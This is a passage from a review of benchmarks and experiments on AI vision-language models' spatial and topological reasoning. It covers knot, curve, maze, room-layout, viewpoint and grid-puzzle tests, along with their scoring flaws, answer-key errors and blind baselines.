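Codes did not always help, either. Liu and Liu found scores clearly above chance on only four tasks, which did not include deciding whether two codes describe the same knot. When Claude had to judge whether two diagrams shared the same standardized code, it scored about 90% from pictures but at chance from the codes themselves. When models had to write codes for 100 drawings, none got any exactly right, and even under a more lenient check, no model's codes gave the right knot for more than four drawings.

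KnotBench has no human baseline, and most people would find a 17-crossing diagram tedious, so its scores cannot show how far models are behind people. It also tested GPT-5, which is several versions older than GPT-6 Astra. The closest newer result is from the Knots task in MindTopo, which has different questions. Its Hard pictures show known knots and links that Ge and colleagues disguised using the second and third Reidemeister moves, with up to 160 crossings. GPT-6 Astra answered 35% of the Hard questions correctly and 89% of the Easy ones, which show undisguised ropes from an angle. Random guessing scores about 14% over the two levels.

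### Nested curves and connected patterns

*CurveBench* (Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can turn a picture of closed curves that never touch into a tree that fully describes its topology. The outside region is the root, and each curve leads to the region just inside it. Two circles side by side give two branches from the root, while one circle inside another gives a single chain. The benchmark has 756 hand-drawn pictures, and an answer counts only if the whole tree is right.

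Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 71.1% on the Easy pictures and 28.7% on the Hard ones, which include polygons, mazes, contour maps and densely packed curves. GPT-5.2 scored 38.9% and 12.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 29.4% and 7.0%.

Miscounting again contributed to the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct number of curves for only 44.5% of the Hard pictures. A tree with the wrong number of regions cannot match the reference, so roughly three-quarters of the model's failures on these pictures involved a miscount, whether or not the nesting was also wrong. The task is not computationally hard, since Mohseni and colleagues used a conventional contour-following program to draft the reference answers, which one person per picture then checked.

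They also tested whether training helps. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, on 210 Easy pictures, with rewards for a correct tree and for a correct number of curves. On new Easy pictures, its accuracy rose from 21.7% to 31.7%, or from 39 to 57 correct answers out of 180. This gain is not very certain, because the 180 answers are four attempts at each of only 45 pictures. On the Hard pictures, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 9.0%, or five more correct answers out of 456. A second version, rewarded only for correct trees, did worse on the Hard pictures than the untrained model. The training therefore helped with simple pictures, but there is little sign that it taught the model a general method for tracing boundaries.

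Raising the limit on answer length improved the Qwen model's score on the Easy pictures more than fine-tuning did. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 2.8% with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 21.7% with a limit of 16,384, a gain of 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning added another 10 points. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the 8,192-token run would wrongly attribute all 29 points to fine-tuning.

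*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, November 2025) uses an even more basic question and is designed so that models cannot find the answer from local details alone. In an ordinary maze question, by contrast, a model can answer "connected" as soon as it finds one path, without taking in the rest of the maze. *TopoPerception*'s images are randomly generated branching patterns from three classes that differ in overall topology. Every image comes with the same question and the same five answer options, two of which are never correct. Guessing among all five options earns 20% on average, and guessing among the three possible ones earns 33.3%.

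On the easiest 300 pictures, which have only 29 by 29 cells, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 33.3%, and OpenAI's o3 scored lowest, at 12%. All seven models chose their options in nearly the same proportions whichever class of picture they saw, so the pictures had almost no effect on their answers.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that, within each company's range, the models with stronger reasoning scored lower. They suggest that reasoning in words may distort what a model sees, but their data are weak evidence for this. If a model's answers do not depend on the picture, its score depends only on how often it chooses one of the three options that can be correct. It would score 12% by choosing one of them about 36% of the time, and 33.3% by always choosing one. The ranking would then reflect the models' preferences among five fixed answers, and would be weak evidence of how well they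 see.

The seven models are also from 2024 and 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 99% on small mazes in MindTopo, so the strongest models can probably now perceive the overall structure of simple pictures. To list which of several points connect, a model must also establish that no path reaches the others, so finding one route by luck is not enough.

### From a wrong answer to its cause

A low score shows that a model failed on particular pictures, with particular instructions and a particular output limit, but the failure can have several causes. In MindTopo's Hole task, for example, GPT-6 Astra got none of the 150 Hard boards right, although people scored 99% on boards of that kind. A third of the Easy boards are of the same kind, and the model got exactly two-thirds of the Easy questions right.

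These boards contain dents that do not count, holes partly covered by a shelf, and holes with a narrow band across the middle. A hole with a band counts as two, and every Hard board has at least one. A model would therefore score 0% if its vision encoder lost the bands, or if it saw them but counted each banded hole once, so the score does not distinguish a vision failure from a counting error.

Ge and colleagues looked for the causes of wrong answers by sampling 35 failures per task from each of two models, Gemini-3.1-Pro and the open-weight InternVL3.5-241B, and giving each of the 910 failures one of seven labels. Among the failures on reasoning questions, 47.5% were misreadings of the picture, 33.8% were failures to follow instructions (including answers that broke off too early), and 11.4% were wrong predictions of how a scene changes, for example when paper folds. Mistakes about what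 stays the same under deformation accounted for less than 2% in either model.

By contrast, about half of the planning failures (50.9%) came from mispredicting the result of a move, breaking the rules of the game or choosing a bad move. Misreadings accounted for 22%, mostly in Pipe, where the models confused the ends of pipe pieces and the direction of the source.

These percentages can depend on the fixed order of the labels, because each failure gets the first label that explains it. If misreading comes before reasoning error, an answer with both faults counts only as a misreading, so better vision would not necessarily remove 47.5% of the reasoning failures. The labeled failures also come from just two models, both far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, whose remaining mistakes may be of other kinds.

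Many of the labelled failures have little to do with topology. Of InternVL3.5-241B's failures on reasoning questions, 46.4% were failures to follow instructions, mostly because the response ended before the model gave a final answer. All of its failures on Untangle happened this way, so they are not evidence of how well it understands ropes. Ge and colleagues allowed at most 2,048 new tokens per answer. That may be too few for a model that works through a large maze in words, because a step-by-step search of a maze 24 cells wide can take several hundred moves.

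In Swap, 67.1% of the failures were misunderstandings of the rules. On Easy boards, both models moved only neighbouring blocks into the gap, as in the familiar sliding puzzle, although the rules allowed any block to move there.

Instructions can also cause errors. The CurveBench prompt first specifies that each link of the tree should be written with the outer region before the inner one, but its line format and example put the inner region first. The scoring program accepts only the inner-first order, so a model that understood the nesting but followed the first instruction would get no credit for its tree. Mohseni and colleagues disclose the inconsistency, but the published scores do not show how many answers it affected.

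Hong's *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* reports controlled experiments on line tracing, in which a model has to follow one chosen line through a picture. The pictures contain other lines close by but keep crossings and overlaps to a minimum, so there is little doubt about where each line goes. Even the strongest models often lost their line and continued along a neighbour, especially when the two looked alike. The paper analyses the models' behaviour and internal activity and attributes the errors to competition from these nearby, similar lines.

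## Benchmark tests of geometry, viewpoint and layout

Questions about distance, angle and direction have exact answers too, but a program can compute them only for a scene that someone has measured. Most benchmarks of this kind therefore use simulated rooms or 3D scans of real rooms. Any error in a scan carries over into the answer key.

### VSI-Bench, 2024 to 2026

Jihan Yang, Fei-Fei Li, Saining Xie and others released VSI-Bench in December 2024, and it is still the most widely used test of this kind. It has 5,130 questions about videos of 288 indoor scenes. Four of its eight question types have numerical answers: the number of chairs, the distance between two objects, the length of an object, and the size of the room. The other four are multiple-choice and cover which object is nearest, in which direction an object lies for someone standing at a second object and facing a third, which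 route to take, and the order in which objects appear.

Numerical answers earn partial credit under a rule called mean relative accuracy. The rule uses ten limits t, from 5% to 50% in steps of 5%:

score = (number of limits t for which |answer − truth| ÷ truth < t) ÷ 10.

If two objects are 3 m apart and a model answers 3.5 m, the error is 16.7%. That is below seven of the ten limits, so the answer earns 0.7.

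Early scores were poor. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) lists 34.0 for GPT-4o and 45.4 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. *ReVSI* (2026), a re-examination of the benchmark, reports that a program also scores 34.0 by always giving the most common answer for each question type, without using the video.

Small models trained specially for such questions now score about twice as high as GPT-4o did. *SpatialSpeak* reports 73.0 for a model built on a VLM with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 71.5 and 72.3 for models with 5 and 10 billion. A general model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, reached 71.8 in *SpaceMCP* (2026) with the help of measuring tools. Larger general models scored lower without tools, with 60.5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 49.2 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro does better than the 4-billion-parameter model on later tests, so these scores alone don't show that the smaller model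 understands rooms better.

### Rotation and perspective

A question about a whole room combines many skills, so a wrong answer does not show which one failed. *SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tests the skills separately, with 2,739 questions covering 51 tasks in seven groups ordered from simple to hard. In the simplest, a model finds the one different car among photographs taken from different angles, or decides which of two objects on a table is on the left. In other groups, the model sees an object before and after it moves or turns and names the direction. The mental-rotation questions describe a turn, such as 135 degrees clockwise, and the model picks the picture that shows the result.

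The hardest group is perspective taking, which means working out how a scene looks from another side. For example, a can of meat stands near the viewer on a table, with a pudding box behind it. If x is measured to the viewer's right and y away from the viewer, both from the centre of the table, the can is at (0, −1) and the box is at (0, 1). For someone who stands at the left side of the table and faces the centre, a point (x, y) has coordinates (−y, x). The can is then at (1, 0), on that person's right, and the box is at (−1, 0), on the left. For someone on the far side, (x, y) becomes (−x, −y), so left and right swap, as do near and far.

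The calculation is trivial once the positions are known, which makes the task useful for diagnosing errors. Some versions of the questions describe the layout of the front view in words, so the model only has to work out the change of viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues report that models fail on these versions too, so misreading the picture cannot be the only problem.

Zhang and colleagues also found a strong egocentric bias, meaning that models tend to answer from the camera's position even when the question specifies another one. For example, two photographs of a person turning their head have opposite correct answers depending on whose perspective the question specifies, because the person's left is the viewer's right. Models were weak on rotation in general, and they contradicted themselves when the researchers reworded a question, such as from whether the mug is in front of the cube to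 whether the cube is in front of the mug.

People scored 91.2%. Models were generally least accurate on the tasks that took people longest, so the benchmark is not just a collection of tasks that are hard only for models. It covers only relations in a horizontal plane, which leaves out above and below. Zhang and colleagues tested 43 models, but they published in April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 came out, so their findings describe earlier models.

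### Predicting a layout after a change

*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict the result of a change to an indoor scene. In its introductory example, a robot taking an envelope from under a book should anticipate that the cup on top of the book will also move. The benchmark has 3,862 questions about 182 scanned scenes. The model sees photographs of a scene, reads a description of a change, and answers a question about the result, which the photographs don't show. A program computes the correct answer by making the same change to the three-dimensional scan.

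There are three levels. At the static level nothing changes, so the questions measure how well a model understands the scene as it is. At the local level one object, along with anything attached to it, shifts, circles or disappears. At the global level the whole layout rotates about a vertical axis.

People averaged 87.2% across the 16 tasks, and random guessing scores 25.9%. The best of the 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 56.7% and Qwen3.7-Plus at 55.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 38.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.7%. The test did not include any GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable models.

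Local changes were the hardest for the strongest models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 67.1% on static questions, 45.3% after a local change, such as moving one lamp, and 69.4% after a global change, such as turning the entire room. Qwen3.7-Plus showed nearly the same pattern. Global changes are probably easier partly because one of the three global tasks requires no update. If a person stands at the sofa and faces the window, the table on their left is still on their left after the room has turned, because the person turns with it. Li and colleagues count 277 questions whose answer stays the same after the change, about 35% of the 785 global questions.

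Qwen3.7-Plus got more than 80% of that task right. Six models trained specifically for spatial tasks scored between 2.3% and 22.3%, below the 31.6% expected from guessing. They must have been picking a wrong option systematically, perhaps by turning the answer along with the room.

General models also scored lowest on directions from an object's point of view. The questions use the camera's frame of reference, an object's, or the fixed axes of the room. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 53.9% in the camera's frame, 58.4% in the room's and 48.3% in an object's. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored 38.5%, 38.7% and 24.0% respectively, so in an object's frame it did about as well as guessing among four options. This matches the egocentric bias in SpinBench, which used different questions and images.

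Newer models do better on a similar operation. In *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model sees one picture with marked objects, reads how far one of them will move, and answers a question about the new arrangement. On photographs of robot workspaces, GPT-6 Astra got 89.9% right and Claude Fable 5.1 got 88.9%, while people got 77.2%. Both models did almost as well as when they were shown a photograph of the result, with gaps of 3.1 and 5.0 percentage points.

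In simulated homes GPT-6 Astra fell to 60.2%, against 64.2% for people. It scored 98.0% on left and right, but picked out the three objects closest to a given one in only 23.3% of cases, compared with 25.0% for people. The human figure for the homes is based on 120 answers, so a four-point difference means little. Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra on half of the questions and Claude Fable 5.1 on a fifth. Even so, the 29-point gap between people and the best model on SpaceCast-Bench is probably out of date for the strongest current models, at least where one picture shows everything relevant. Most SpaceCast-Bench questions are harder because they require a model to combine several views.

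### How the form of the answer changes the score

Most benchmarks require answers in text, even though pointing at a spot is easier than giving its coordinates. This requirement excludes models that output images. *Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpatialGen-Bench to compare models that answer in text with models that answer in images on the same questions. It has 470 items in 14 tasks, from counting and comparing depth to planning a path.

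A text model replies with an option, a number or coordinates. An image model is instructed to draw its answer in a fixed format, such as a mark on every object it counts, a mask over a region or a line for a route. In most tasks, a program then converts the drawing into the original benchmark's answer format, and the original scoring rule applies to both kinds of answer. Where no program can do this, a VLM reads the drawing. The VLM is not given the original picture or the question, so it cannot solve the problem itself.

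Image models were competitive where the answer is something to draw, but text models were clearly better where a question requires combining several relations or making a precise transformation. Most of the image models' failures were spatial mistakes rather than drawings the program could not read. However, both scores and rankings changed when Wang and colleagues had one general VLM interpret all the drawings instead.

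Some scoring rules are generous. Questions on where to grasp or press an object are scored by mask precision, the share of the marked area that lies inside the correct region. A model can therefore earn full credit by marking a tiny spot in the right place, even if it cannot identify how far the region extends. Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, so the results again describe models older than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

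Multiple-choice options also raise scores. In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) asked 1,400 questions about cluttered real photographs with and without four answer options. GPT-5-mini scored 54.29% with options and 40.93% without. That is about the gain expected from guessing, since a model that knew 40.93% of the answers and guessed the rest among four options would score 55.7%. People scored 64.93% without options and 87.57% with them, well above the 73.7% expected from guessing. They presumably used the options to rule out wrong answers or to understand the question, which GPT-5-mini apparently did much less.

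How long a model may spend on a question also matters. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off and a limit of 128 tokens, while people had no time limit. On naming the face opposite a highlighted one in a paper cut-out that folds into a cube, the model scored 59.3% and people scored 80.8%. On counting the cubes in a tower with some of them hidden, the scores were 33.3% and 68.8%. On FlowBench's simulated homes, GPT-6 Astra gained 5.6 points when Liu and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest.

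### What the newest models still get wrong

No published scores on SpinBench, SpaceCast-Bench or SpatialGen-Bench cover the models of late 2026, but scores on several other tests do. MMSI-Bench gives a model several pictures of one scene and asks about positions, sizes and movement. *S-Agent 2.0* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 41.9% for GPT-5.4, 53.2% for GPT-5.6 and 71.0% for GPT-6. GPT-6 did best at working out how the camera had moved (89.2%) and worst at relating the camera's position to an object's (58.1%) and one object's position to another's (61.7%).

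Absolute distance is a clearer weakness. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's scores on 500 questions about recorded scenes. The model got 97.6% right on height, 92.8% on relative position and 91.6% on depth, but 72.3% on rotation, 50.0% on translation and 27.4% on distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored slightly higher overall (74.2% against 71.8%) but also did badly on distance (33.3%). Pictures alone do not determine absolute scale, so better reasoning could not remove all such errors.

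In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on spatial questions from existing benchmarks and let the models write and run Python. Gemini 4 Argon answered 71.6% correctly, OpenAI's Astra 69.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 67.5% and Anthropic's Fable 62.0%. On a separate set of geometric problems, the models had to estimate position and orientation, together called a pose. Astra had the smallest average orientation error, 17.2 degrees, and Gemini 4 Argon had the smallest average position error, 105.6 cm. An error of a metre is too large for guiding a robot's hand, though it hardly matters for judging which of two chairs is nearer.

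### Scores without the picture

A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture or video without seeing it. For example, most refrigerators are of similar height, so a model can give a good estimate of the height of one in a video without the video. To check for this, researchers run a blind baseline, in which they ask the model the same questions without the picture or video.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that an ordinary blind baseline measures what a model already knows, but misses regularities it can learn from how a benchmark's makers generated the questions. In CV-Bench, another spatial benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that include one.

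Brown and colleagues measured how much a model could gain from such regularities. They split each benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers of four parts, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. Training raised its score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench. It gained only 5.4 points on MMStar, whose makers had chosen questions that need the picture.

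This procedure uses the test's own answers, which no honest developer would do, so it shows that a shortcut exists but not that any developer has used it. In a second experiment, closer to normal practice, Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions generated from other rooms with VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points, to 57.1. When they tested it without any video, its score rose by 18.8 points, to 44.7. Most of the apparent improvement in spatial reasoning was therefore possible without the video. The score without video is also close to the 45.4 that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored with it, although the two averages weight the question types differently.

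The counting questions in VSI-Bench allow such a shortcut. None has the answer 1, and 53% have the answer 2. Always answering 2 scores 62 points, because the scoring rule also gives that answer 40% credit when the true count is 3. Gemini 3 Pro, which presumably tried to count, scored 45.3.

Brown and colleagues also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, which drops 2,768 of the 5,130 questions using hand-written filters. On this version, the trained LLaVA model's score falls from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video, which widens the gap between the two scores. Dropping the same number of questions at random leaves the gap unchanged. However, the filters also change the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions on relative direction but 2.3% of the easy ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

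### Wrong labels and missing evidence

VSI-Bench takes its reference answers from scans made for other purposes, and the scans contain mistakes. Some omit or mislabel objects that are plainly visible in the video, and others record impossible heights for doors and windows. The benchmark also computes room area from the scanned points with an algorithm that gives wrong results when a scan is noisy or a room has no clear boundary.

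Some questions also can't be answered from the frames the model receives. The correct answers are based on the whole video, which can run to thousands of frames, but many models process only 16, 32 or 64 of them. If a lamp appears only between two sampled frames, the model has to guess how far it is from the door.

*ReVSI* rebuilds the benchmark to remove both problems. It has new hand-made labels for 5,365 objects in 381 scenes, new questions that were individually checked, and separate answer keys for 16, 32 and 64 frames and for the full video. It also evens out the counts and leaves out distances below a metre, which a model can often judge from a single frame.

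The strongest general models kept or improved their scores on the new questions. Gemini 3 Pro went from 60.5 to 60.9, and its counting score rose from 45.3 to 60.1, which suggests that many of its apparent counting errors were label errors. Scores for open-weight models fell, for example from 61.8 to 53.3 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Scores have since risen. In tests by Gong and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached about 81 as a coding agent without special perception tools.

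The researchers then deleted every frame that showed the object in question and asked the models how many such objects there were. People always gave the correct answer, zero. GPT-5.2 answered zero 74.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%. InternVL3.5-38B, which had counted about as well as Qwen3-VL-32B on the real videos, did so 9.1% of the time. When the video was entirely black, InternVL3.5-38B answered zero in only 1.2% of cases, and the InternVL models consistently answered 2. When asked for the size of an object, InternVL3.5-38B scored 48.6 points with a black video and 70.2 with the real one, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.3 and 68.6. The two models scored almost equally on size questions with real videos, and only the test without visual evidence showed that they were reaching their answers in quite different ways.

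### Models trained for spatial tasks

The choice of benchmark affects scores most for models trained specially on spatial questions. The table compares three of these models with Gemini 3 Flash, a general model. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | VSI-Bench | ReVSI | SpaceCast-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.9 | 57.6 | 56.7 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 67.5 | 49.1 | 26–28 |
| VST-7B | 65.2 | 46.4 | 25.7 |
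| SpaceR-7B | 43.5 | 30.5 | 26–28 |
| Guessing | 34.0 | 31.4 | 25.9 |

Guessing means always giving the most common answer to each type of question on the first two benchmarks, and choosing at random on SpaceCast-Bench. The version of VST-7B tested on SpaceCast-Bench had additional reinforcement learning.

Gemini 3 Flash scored almost the same on all three benchmarks. The spatially trained models did well on VSI-Bench, worse on *ReVSI*, where the labels are correct and the answers harder to guess, and no better than chance on SpaceCast-Bench. The six specialised models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, below every general model in the study, including one with only 2 billion parameters. When the object to be counted was not in the video, the specialised models in the *ReVSI* tests gave the correct answer, zero, at most 8.1% of the time.

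Li and colleagues conclude that existing spatial training does not carry over to updating a scene after a change. That is likely, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of training. VST-7B and SpaceR build on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model that Li and colleagues did not test, so part of the deficit may come from the base model. They also prompted every model to use a chain of thought, which may suit some specialised models badly.

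The *ReVSI* tests do include the starting models, and the results are mixed. Training raised the score of VST-7B's starting model from 32.6 to 65.2 on VSI-Bench, but only from 32.6 to 46.4 on the corrected questions. SpaceR gained 5.8 points on VSI-Bench and lost 3.4 on the corrected version. Most of these models were trained on questions generated in the same way as VSI-Bench's, with the same noisy scans and lopsided answers, so they could have learned that rooms usually contain two of each object.

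### Consistency across repeats

A score of 97% on simple questions could come from a model that always fails on the same 3% or from one that occasionally fails on any of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from November, distinguished these cases using 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family have the same logic but different names, colours or layouts. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

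They calculated the chance that four of the six answers, drawn at random, are all correct. This chance is 1 if all six are right, 1/3 if five are right, 1/15 if four are right and 0 if fewer are right. Multiplying the four chances in a family gives the probability that all 16 drawn answers are correct. A single mistake in a family's 24 answers lowers its score from 100% to 33%.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The table shows results for some of the newest models, in percent. The last column covers only the 27 families on spatial relations and keeping track of positions.

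| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, spatial and positional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 73.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 74.3 |

The last column is imprecise because it covers so few spatial families. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra runs from 77.8% to 100% and overlaps those of all the other models in the table. About 2.5 points of Claude Fable 5.2's overall shortfall come from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures.

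If every answer had the same independent 97.8% chance of being right, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right 70% of the time. It gets all 16 right much more often than that because its mistakes fall on the same few questions each time. For most other models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions they always get wrong and half from questions they sometimes get wrong. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong or missing, compared with 11 for the other three variants combined.

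The questions are not a representative sample of easy tasks, because each was included only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed it. Individual volunteers averaged 90.8% on the original question from each family, even after Kelly and colleagues dropped every question that fewer than three of four volunteers solved. On a single try, the best models beat the average volunteer. Volunteers did not answer the same question four times, so it is unknown how people would score on the stricter measure.

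Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. The two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model assigned these labels, and a second one agreed on 84% of the cases. The percentages mostly describe weak models, because the six lowest-ranked of the 18 models produced about two-thirds of all failures and the five best produced fewer than a tenth.

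More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on the stricter measure fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 points on questions about vision. Longer reasoning does little to help a model that has already misread the picture, for example by mistaking which way an arrow points.

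## Experiments that locate the failure inside the model

Researchers can rarely tell from a benchmark score which step a model got wrong. To find out, they vary one thing, such as how a grid is written or which layers they train, and check whether the score changes. They also read the model's activations to see whether they contain the information missing from its answer. Reading activations requires the weights, so most of these experiments use small open-weight models, and nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can repeat them on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

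### Puzzles with planted errors

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, March 2026) tests models on grid puzzles written as plain text, so the vision encoder can't be the cause of any failures. It has 900 puzzles, 50 for each of six families at each of three difficulty levels. Models can write up to 100,000 tokens but can't run code, and a program accepts an answer only if it obeys every rule. The table gives the scores, in percent, of GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the nine models.

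| Family | Goal | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Free | Join matching letters with paths that never cross and together fill the grid | 66 | 22 | 2 |
| Bridges | Link numbered islands so that each has the stated number of bridges and all of them connect | 90 | 72 | 44 |
| Loopy | Draw a single closed loop that uses the stated number of edges around each numbered cell | 32 | 0 | 0 |
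| Galaxies | Divide the grid into regions, each with rotational symmetry about a marked centre | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Undead | Place monsters so that the right number is visible along lines of sight that mirrors bend | 88 | 80 | 52 |
| Pattern | Fill in cells to match the run lengths given for each row and column | 92 | 90 | 44 |
| Average | | 71 | 44 | 24 |

On the hard level, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 10% and Gemini 3 Flash 9%. Some puzzle families depend less on topology than others. Undead is about lines of sight and Pattern is largely about counting, and they were two of the three families where GPT-5-mini held up best. It solved no medium or hard puzzles in Loopy, where the edges must form one closed loop across the whole grid. Maniparambil and colleagues describe the hard puzzles as routine for skilled people, but the human evidence they cite covers only easy ones.

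One study of why models fail began by having GPT-5-mini label the mistakes in 455 failed solutions by DeepSeek V3.2. In 33% of these, the model retraced reasoning it had already tried. In 32%, it committed early to a wrong configuration and kept building on it (premature commitment). Only 4% contained a move that breaks the rules (constraint forgetting). These counts can't show which mistakes caused the failures, since a model that has already gone wrong will also repeat its reasoning.

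So the researchers gave DeepSeek a puzzle with roughly the first 15% of a correct solution and had it finish the rest. In other runs, they put one kind of error into that opening. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with a correct opening, then the change in percentage points for each kind of error.

| Opening | Bridges | Undead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.2 | 44.7 |
| Premature commitment: a wrong branch replaces the correct moves | −20.8 | −11.3 |
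| Constraint forgetting: the last step breaks a rule | −10.6 | −11.3 |
| Lost state: recent drawings of the board contradict the list of moves | −7.8 | −11.7 |
| Repeated reasoning: two wrong paths, each tried and then abandoned | −4.0 | −5.7 |

The two changes for repeated reasoning, and the −7.8 for lost state on Bridges, could be due to chance. Premature commitment did no harm on easy Bridges puzzles, but cut the success rate from 82% to 43% on medium ones and from 32% to 8% on hard ones. The loss of a correct opening does not explain these drops, because DeepSeek had solved 74% of similar puzzles from scratch. It mostly failed to abandon a bad start. Constraint forgetting was rare but also did substantial harm, while repeated reasoning was common but had no measurable effect on Bridges.

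The case is weaker on Undead, where a control with random filler of the same length lowered accuracy by 9.0 points, a significant drop nearly as large as the one from planted errors. Also, because the design tests whether a model can recover from planted mistakes, it doesn't measure how often the model's own mistakes decide the outcome.

### The same puzzles in another format

A model receives a text grid as tokens that straddle cell boundaries. Maniparambil and colleagues rewrote every puzzle as comma-separated integers so that each row takes the same number of tokens. Averaged over the three levels, Gemini 3 Flash gained 37 points on Bridges and 32 on Galaxies. DeepSeek gained 28 on Galaxies but lost 26 on Undead, and GPT-5-mini lost 22 on Pattern. The new format changes the symbols as well as aligning the cells, so the gains may not come from alignment alone. The losses suggest that some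 puzzles are easier to read in their original symbols.

The gains on Galaxies came almost entirely from easy puzzles, where Gemini rose from 16% to 98%. On hard Galaxies and hard Loopy puzzles, every model scored zero in every format. GPT-5-mini had the best hard-tier average, 24%, using the original text format. On hard Bridges, however, Gemini rose from 22% to 86%, and to 90% when the integers came as a nested list.

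The other remedy was a set of tools. DeepSeek still read the hard Bridges puzzles as text, but an external program now applied its moves, redrew the board on request, and reported how many bridges each island still lacked, which moves were legal and which islands were connected. The program never suggested a move. Accuracy rose from 40% to 50%, which is 25 puzzles out of 50 instead of 20. Treating the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

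√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.099,

or about ten percentage points. The gain is therefore one standard error, and a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in three.

Comparing the tools with each other is more informative. DeepSeek solved 26% with only the tools that apply a move and redraw the board, compared with 50% with the full set, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. A list of numbers helped it, but a fresh drawing of the board did not. Nine changes to the prompt, such as advice to plan ahead or worked examples of recovering from a mistake, brought no significant improvement.

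Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck on Bridges is extracting constraints from a spatial layout, more than reasoning over them. The format results support this better than the tool results do. With the integer format and no tools, DeepSeek solved 74% of the hard Bridges puzzles, a gain of 34 points and well over three standard errors. With the full set of tools, every board it submitted was valid, up from half, but it still solved only half of the puzzles. If extraction were the only obstacle, tools that supply the constraints should have removed more of the failures. The tools also keep track of the state for the model, so their results can't separate the effect of extracting constraints from the effect of tracking them.

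The advantage of integers over a text drawing resembles GPT-5's advantage with codes over pictures in KnotBench, though here both versions are text.

### Point clouds without objects

Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (November 2026) looked further inside the model in *Sophon*. Their benchmark shows a set of blue points and a red copy that a program has shifted, rotated or rescaled. The points lie on a line, on an ordinary x–y grid or on a polar grid, which locates points by distance and angle from a centre. A question may ask whether the two sets are aligned, which way the red points should move, which of two pictures is better aligned, or how large the change is. The pictures contain no furniture or tableware, so a model can't rely on where such things usually are.

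On Sophon, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82.6%, GPT-5.4 81.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 77.2%. Thirty untrained people scored between 84% and 94% on seven of the eight groups of non-numerical questions, and 71% on the eighth. Four open-weight models scored between 47.7% and 54.7%, close to chance. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about the direction of a rotation, although it scores 88.8% on the spatial part of BLINK, a benchmark of ordinary photographs.

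Gazak and colleagues then followed the information through four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

1. Linear probes on the vision encoders identified the direction of the change 83% to 85% of the time.
2. Probes on the language model told left from right 80% to 86% of the time at the last layer, at the position where the model produces its answer. Accuracy stayed within a few points of that at the earlier layers.
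3. When LLaVA-NeXT received the coordinates as text instead of a picture, its accuracy on the line questions rose from 47% to 89% for alignment and from 41% to 85% for direction.
4. Before answering, the models gave high probability to the words on offer, such as "left" and "right", but chose between them at random.

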